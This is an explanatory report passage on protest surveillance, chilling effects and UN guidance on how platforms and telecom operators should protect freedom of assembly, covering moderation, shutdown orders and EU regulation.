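The police banned Budapest Pride in June 2025, but the city's mayor backed the march and, by most estimates, more than 100,000 people attended. The police later said they would not take action against participants. Three Hungarian organisations still listed the facial recognition law as a main concern in their evidence for a 2026 UN report. They warn in the Hungarian Helsinki Committee's *Submission to the UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Peaceful Assembly* that the authorities can capture, analyse and keep the biometric data of peaceful demonstrators who have done nothing wrong.

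Outside the EU, the British government has promised new laws on facial recognition cameras. According to TechRadar's *UK policing minister promises new facial recognition camera laws*, the minister accepted that police must use the technology proportionately, after civil liberties groups called it intrusive and indiscriminate.

On 19 June 2026, Ben Saul, the UN special rapporteur on human rights and counter-terrorism, issued a position paper on facial recognition in law enforcement, counter-terrorism and national security (Nexa, 2026). The EU's AI Act exempts systems used exclusively for national security, which is an important gap in the EU rules. Three days later, UN News publicised a UN rapporteur's warning that unregulated use of facial recognition by police and intelligence services could erode fundamental rights. The example given, reproduced in *El rostro no es un dato cualquiera*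 (2026), is a person who marches silently without a placard and whose face ends up in a police database without their knowledge.

### Evidence of chilling effects

A chilling effect occurs when people give up or change lawful activity because they fear the consequences of being watched. Voule wrote that identifying everyone at public events has "significant" chilling effects, citing an article by Daragh Murray and Pete Fussey. The size of these effects matters when judging whether surveillance is proportionate, but nobody can count the people who stayed at home, whereas police can count the arrests they make with a surveillance tool. Murray, Fussey and colleagues (2023) argue in *The Chilling Effects of Surveillance and Human Rights* that courts may therefore underestimate the harm.

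Researchers interviewed 32 people in Uganda and 12 in Zimbabwe, including opposition politicians, human rights defenders and journalists. All had experienced government surveillance or strongly suspected it. Interviewees overwhelmingly reported that fear of surveillance led to self-censorship, made people avoid anyone they believed the state was watching, and weakened the trust that groups need to organise. The accounts from the two countries were very similar.

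Gina Romero, who succeeded Voule as special rapporteur in 2024, carried out a larger study with Fussey and Murray. They gathered testimony from 152 activists, human rights defenders and journalists in 84 states, all of them targets of digital surveillance. According to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*, some stayed away from assemblies, avoided certain people or stopped using social media. Others remained active but switched to encrypted messages or softened their language. The study linked police drones in Chile and Brazil to anxiety, depression and post-traumatic stress in the communities they flew over.

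The effects on associations are less visible. *The Quiet Erosion of Collective Action Under Digital Surveillance* (Romero, 2026) describes organisations that spend scarce money on digital security, or delete their websites and archives to protect staff. These organisations then become harder for donors to notice.

The study is the basis of Romero's report to the Human Rights Council, A/HRC/62/45, which she presented on 23 June 2026. *On the State's Radar* (Ghosh, 2026) recommends that states weigh the harm of each new technology against its usefulness in context. Romero also wants governments and companies to assess the combined effect of surveillance systems. A camera may seem a minor intrusion by itself, but it may seem more serious to an activist who also expects spyware and informers. This is a reasonable way to assess harm before buying a system, but it is harder to use in court, where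 a claimant usually has to challenge a particular measure and show what damage it did.

The European Union accepted in its reply (EEAS, *HRC62*, 2026) that chilling effects change how people take part in public life as well as whether they do. But the reply refers to the effects of "arbitrary and unlawful surveillance". Lawful surveillance may also change behaviour, since Romero's study found that even suspected surveillance can.

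Interviews with people whom governments have already targeted can show how fear spreads and how it affects friendships, groups and campaigns, but not how common these effects are among ordinary marchers, who have less reason to expect surveillance. Activists who have given up entirely may be harder to find, so interviews may miss some of the worst effects. Interviews also cannot isolate the effect of facial recognition. Murray and colleagues did not try to separate the techniques, because their interviewees faced a mixture of physical and digital surveillance.

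Quantitative studies provide stronger evidence of cause and effect, but mostly for online behaviour. In *We Are Living in a Chilling New Era*, the legal scholar Jonathon Penney describes his study of Wikipedia use after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in 2013. He found clear evidence that the revelations deterred people from reading certain articles. In a field experiment with a representative sample, Festic, Buchi and colleagues found that digital monitoring caused self-censorship.

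*AI-tocracy* (2023), by Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman, compared Chinese government purchases of facial recognition with records of local unrest. Authorities bought more of the technology after unrest. To isolate the effect of these purchases, the study used the fact that people protest more in good weather. This increase was smaller where authorities had bought more facial recognition. The finding suggests that the technology suppresses protest, but does not show whether it does so by frightening people or by helping police to stop them. The result may not apply to countries where protesters face milder punishment. Budapest Pride drew a record turnout despite the threat of facial recognition and fines, although the threat may have kept some people away.

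## What technology companies are asked to do

Governments rely on companies for many of the measures Voule criticised. Network operators cut the internet when officials order it, and platforms hold data that police use to find protesters. Companies also decide for themselves which posts to remove or promote. Voule asked them to respect freedom of assembly and association in all these activities, although no treaty obliges them to.

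### A duty for states and a responsibility for companies

Voule took his framework from the United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights*, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in June 2011. John Ruggie, a Harvard professor, developed the principles during six years of talks with governments, companies and campaigners. Under them, states "must" protect people from human rights abuse by businesses, while businesses "should" respect human rights.

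"Must" reflects treaties that already bind states. A state may break international law if it fails to take appropriate steps to prevent, investigate, punish and redress abuse by companies, though it is not responsible for every abuse they commit. "Should" expresses a global standard of conduct expected of companies, which is not based on a treaty and applies even where a government ignores its own obligations. The principles create no new duties in international law, and a company's legal liability depends largely on national law.

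Suppose a platform gives police the name behind an anonymous protest page, and the police jail the organiser for calling a peaceful march. The state has violated the Covenant. The platform has fallen short of the Guiding Principles, but the organiser cannot bring a complaint against it to the UN Human Rights Committee. To sue it, she would need a national law, for example on privacy. Voule blurs this distinction in paragraph 18 by calling the company's responsibility an "obligation". His position is easier to defend in paragraph 80, where he asks states to pass laws that would make this responsibility a legal obligation.

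Under the principles, each company should publish a policy commitment, have a way to remedy harm, and carry out human rights due diligence. Due diligence means continually assessing the company's effects on people's rights, acting on the findings, checking whether the action worked and reporting on it. A company that causes or contributes to harm should stop doing so. If its only link to the harm is through a business partner, it should use its influence over that partner. If it has too little influence and cannot gain more, it should consider ending the relationship.

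### How companies can harm assemblies

Voule describes several ways companies can obstruct a protest movement, sometimes without intending to. They may hand users' data to a government, including after informal pressure that leaves no public record. They also moderate content by removing posts or suspending accounts that break their rules. Because platforms rely on users to report violations, a movement's opponents can organise mass complaints against a well-known activist. Software that flags posts for removal makes the problem worse.

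Ranking systems determine which posts and groups people see, sometimes based on inferred political views. This helps organisers reach sympathisers, but a change in the ranking may hide a movement from a wider audience even if nothing is removed, and its members have no way to find out why.

Voule also objects that few companies let people use pseudonyms. A real-name rule can expose an organiser to arrest or force her off the platform. But he does not mention pseudonyms in his recommendations to companies, and he asks only states to protect anonymity (paragraph 73).

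### A protest page from complaint to appeal

An organizer might use a pseudonym to run a page for a march on Saturday. On Wednesday night, 3,000 accounts could report the page for inciting violence, and software could suspend it within an hour.

The platform could have foreseen this when it designed its complaints system. Under paragraph 86(a), it should assess how new or modified products affect assembly and association, consult civil society and have an accredited outside expert validate the assessment. It might then have decided that the number of complaints alone should never trigger a suspension.

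Paragraph 86(b) of the report asks companies to build early warning systems and to support tools that detect bots and accounts linked to states. These tools could harm organisers who use pseudonyms, because a search for false identities may expose them. The tools would be safer if they detected coordinated behaviour and did not check whether names were real.

Paragraphs 85 and 87 apply to the suspension. The platform should have clear rules with detailed examples, be open about its use of automated review, and respect due process. At a minimum, the organiser needs to know which rule she was found to have broken and whether a person or a program made that decision.

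In paragraph 89, Voule calls for an accessible and effective complaints procedure. He sets no deadline, although timing matters more for assemblies than for most other uses of a platform. If a reviewer restores a march's page after the march has taken place, people can read the posts again but can no longer attend. In paragraph 63, Voule also asks companies to provide compensation, which would be hard to calculate for a march that failed.

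In paragraph 88, Voule asks for independent oversight to "monitor the outcome" of moderation decisions. That could mean a body that hears the organiser's case, or an auditor who checks a sample of decisions long afterwards. Kaye and Jason Pielemeier are clearer in *The right way to regulate digital harms* (2020), where they say they want companies to let users appeal to independent bodies.

Companies should also publish figures on government requests and on removals under their own rules, according to paragraph 87 of the report. These figures could fail to show a government's role in an account suspension. If officials organised complaints through ordinary accounts, the company would count the resulting suspension as enforcement of its own rules.

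In 2019 Voule found that some companies considered freedom of expression and privacy in their risk assessments, but not assembly and association. Many of the companies he met recognised that these rights were important but had made no policy commitment to them. He names no companies here, so the published evidence doesn't fully support the finding. The omission still matters, because a company that assesses only risks to expression may consider whether a post should stay up but not whether people can find the meeting place in time.

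### Whether tests for states suit platforms

In paragraph 64, Voule proposes that companies judge their decisions by legality, necessity and legitimacy, the tests a state must pass when it restricts a right. David Kaye had proposed the same approach for freedom of expression in a 2018 report, which Di Stefano (2024), in *The "Limits" of International Human Rights Law in Content Moderation*, calls a turning point.

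The tests work well for the suspended page. A rule against "content that may cause unrest" would be too vague. Suspending the page over one follower's threatening comment would be unnecessary, because the platform could delete the comment instead.

The report's recommendations give companies less guidance if a protest organiser posts a call to block a motorway until a minister resigns. The blockade would be illegal but not violent, and it might delay ambulances. One platform could leave the post up, another could add a warning and a third could remove it, and each could defend its choice as necessary.

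Evelyn Douek's *The Limits of International Law in Content Moderation* (2021) argues that human rights law leaves platforms wide discretion in many hard cases. Companies may have embraced it because they can gain legitimacy from it without changing much. Douek also doubts their competence to apply it. Kaye himself accepted that companies cannot assess threats to national security and public order as governments can. A platform that makes millions of decisions also cannot have an independent arbiter assess each one.

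Douek adds that the law does not settle how far a platform may consider its own business interests. A platform that never removed lawful spam would become unusable, but providing a pleasant service is not one of the Covenant's legitimate aims. The law is even harder to apply to ranking, which Voule expressly includes, because every feed places some posts below others and there is no neutral order against which to measure a restriction.

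Kaye answered the charge of vagueness in 2019, before Douek's article appeared. He wrote that companies have "ample jurisprudence to draw from", including rulings by regional and national courts and the work of UN bodies. Douek quotes him and replies that these sources conflict. For example, the EU's Court of Justice has accepted automatic upload filters in some cases, while the American Convention on Human Rights forbids prior restraint of speech.

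Evelyn Aswad, a law professor and member of Meta's Oversight Board, would avoid such conflicts by leaving out the regional courts. In her Stanford Law School talk, *International Human Rights Law, Social Media, & Content Moderation*, she argues that the Guiding Principles refer only to UN standards. These protect more speech than the European Court of Human Rights does, partly because they always require the least intrusive measure. Her approach is more consistent, but it excludes much of the case law Kaye relied on. The two defenders therefore disagree about which law a platform should apply, which supports Douek's criticism.

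Voule's proposal looks better when compared with the alternatives. Douek concedes that human rights law may be the least bad option, since one country's laws do not suit a global platform and companies' existing rules are not based on firm principles. Human rights law also helps companies resist governments. In *But Facebook's Not a Country* (2020), Susan Benesch quotes Kaye's argument that a single set of standards gives companies "forceful normative responses" to undue state restrictions. A company that refuses to remove the protest page can then cite the state's treaty obligations as well as the company's own terms of service.

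### When a government gives the order

Voule asks companies to resist government demands within the law. Under paragraph 84, they should prevent or reduce harm "to the maximum extent allowed by law", and under paragraph 86 they should use their leverage to challenge undue requests. Global NAPs' *Guiding Principle 23* similarly states that companies should comply with all applicable laws and seek ways to honour human rights when the two conflict. BIICL, a legal research institute in London, lists responses that include court action, delay, "responsible non-compliance" and leaving the country, but Voule's wording seems to exclude non-compliance.

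A platform with no staff in a country can refuse an order more easily than a network operator can. If an official phones a mobile operator the night before a march and demands that it cut data in the city centre, the operator should ask for a written order that cites the law. If only a minister can order a shutdown, the operator can lawfully refuse the official's demand.

If a valid order then arrives, the operator can limit the shutdown to the streets and hours it specifies, warn customers where the law permits, and challenge the order in court. But the court may not rule until after the march, and the government could revoke the operator's licence or arrest its staff in the meantime. Voule holds that a state can never justify a shutdown, yet an operator that carries one out may still have done everything he asks in paragraph 84. If the operator leaves the country instead, that might not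 help protesters either, because the network's new owner could be more compliant.

Few operators promise even limited resistance to shutdown orders. Ranking Digital Rights' *Executive Summary* (2026) compares what 12 large telecom companies publish about their policies. All 12 acknowledged that governments may require them to carry out shutdowns, and eight disclosed how they handle such orders. Only Telefónica, Telenor and Vodafone committed to pushing back against orders they consider inappropriate, and only MTN committed to notifying affected users. According to Ranking Digital Rights' *2026 RDR Index reveals uneven progress and persistent transparency gaps* (2026), the industry's largest companies are less transparent about shutdowns and censorship demands than they were four years ago. The index measures disclosure, so it may not capture resistance that operators don't make public.

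Voule also urged companies to join bodies such as the Global Network Initiative, where independent assessors check how members respond to government pressure. Some large operators have since left the initiative, Telefónica in 2022 and Vodafone and MTN in 2024–25. Douek recalls that, before Edward Snowden's disclosures, the assessments failed to reveal how much data members were sharing with the US government. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a founding member that campaigns for digital rights, resigned over this in 2013.

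### Commitments and laws in 2025 and 2026

A company that endorses the Guiding Principles has already committed itself to freedom of assembly in general terms, because the principles cover every right in the Covenant. Voule wanted companies to name that freedom explicitly so that they would consider it in practice. Eleven of the 12 telecom companies say their due diligence covers users' freedom of expression or privacy, the same two rights that Voule found companies addressing in 2019. Ranking Digital Rights focuses on governance, expression and privacy, so its scores give companies little incentive to consider assembly separately.

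Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has set up the best-known system of independent review. The company announced the plan in November 2018, before Voule published his report. Its Oversight Board of outside experts can overturn Meta's decisions on individual posts. Meta has agreed to comply with these rulings, but the Board's wider recommendations are not binding. *The Meta Oversight Board's Human Rights Future* likens the Board to a human rights tribunal and argues that it uses human rights standards to press Meta for better rules. The Board hears only a small selection of cases, so the organiser would have little chance of a ruling before Saturday.

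The EU's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires much of what Voule recommended. Platforms, except those run by the smallest firms, must give reasons for a suspension and offer a free appeal that is not decided by software alone. Users can then go to a certified outside body, though its decision does not bind the platform. Platforms must also temporarily stop processing complaints from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded ones, but this rule would not stop 3,000 accounts from each complaining once.

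The Act also requires regular public reports on removals, automated moderation and orders from EU authorities. The largest platforms must assess how their services, including their ranking systems, affect fundamental rights. The Act names expression and privacy among these rights but covers assembly only through its general wording.

Large platforms still disclose too little, and none scored above 50 per cent, according to Ranking Digital Rights' *2025 RDR Index spotlights stagnation from Big Tech despite seismic shifts* (2025). Microsoft came first with the same score as in 2022, while X fell from first to seventh after the largest drop in the index's history. Most companies did not regularly assess how enforcing their rules affects users' rights, so they could easily overlook the danger of mass complaints. In December 2025 the European Commission fined X 120 million euros under the Digital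 Services Act, partly for failings in its advertising database and in researchers' access to data.

Regulation can also push platforms to remove more content. Kaye and Pielemeier criticised an EU proposal that would have made companies filter for terrorist content and remove it within an hour, which smaller firms could hardly afford. The EU adopted the one-hour deadline in 2021 but did not make filters compulsory. The deadline gives platforms good reason to suspend a page before examining it.

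Voule's request for mandatory due diligence had a precedent in a 2017 French law. The EU adopted a due diligence directive in 2024. White & Case's *Simplified, not abandoned* explains that it covers human rights harm across companies' operations and supply chains. The directive's annex refers to assembly and association under articles 21 and 22 of the Covenant, although its examples concern trade unions.

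The EU weakened its due diligence directive before companies had to comply. The amendments entered into force on 18 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *EU Council approves Omnibus I Directive* (2026). The directive originally covered EU companies with more than 1,000 employees and 450 million euros in turnover. Clifford Chance's *Omnibus I the European Union concludes CSDDD and CSRD reforms* (2026) puts the new thresholds at 5,000 employees and 1.5 billion euros. For companies from outside the EU, the only test is whether their turnover within the EU exceeds 1.5 billion euros. Meta and Google easily exceed that, but a messaging app that protesters use widely could fall below it.

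The amendments also removed the EU-wide rules on civil liability, so anyone seeking compensation must rely on national law. Regulators will be able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *Omnibus I CSRD and CS3D simplification* (2026). Companies have until July 2029 to comply, ten years after Voule presented his report.
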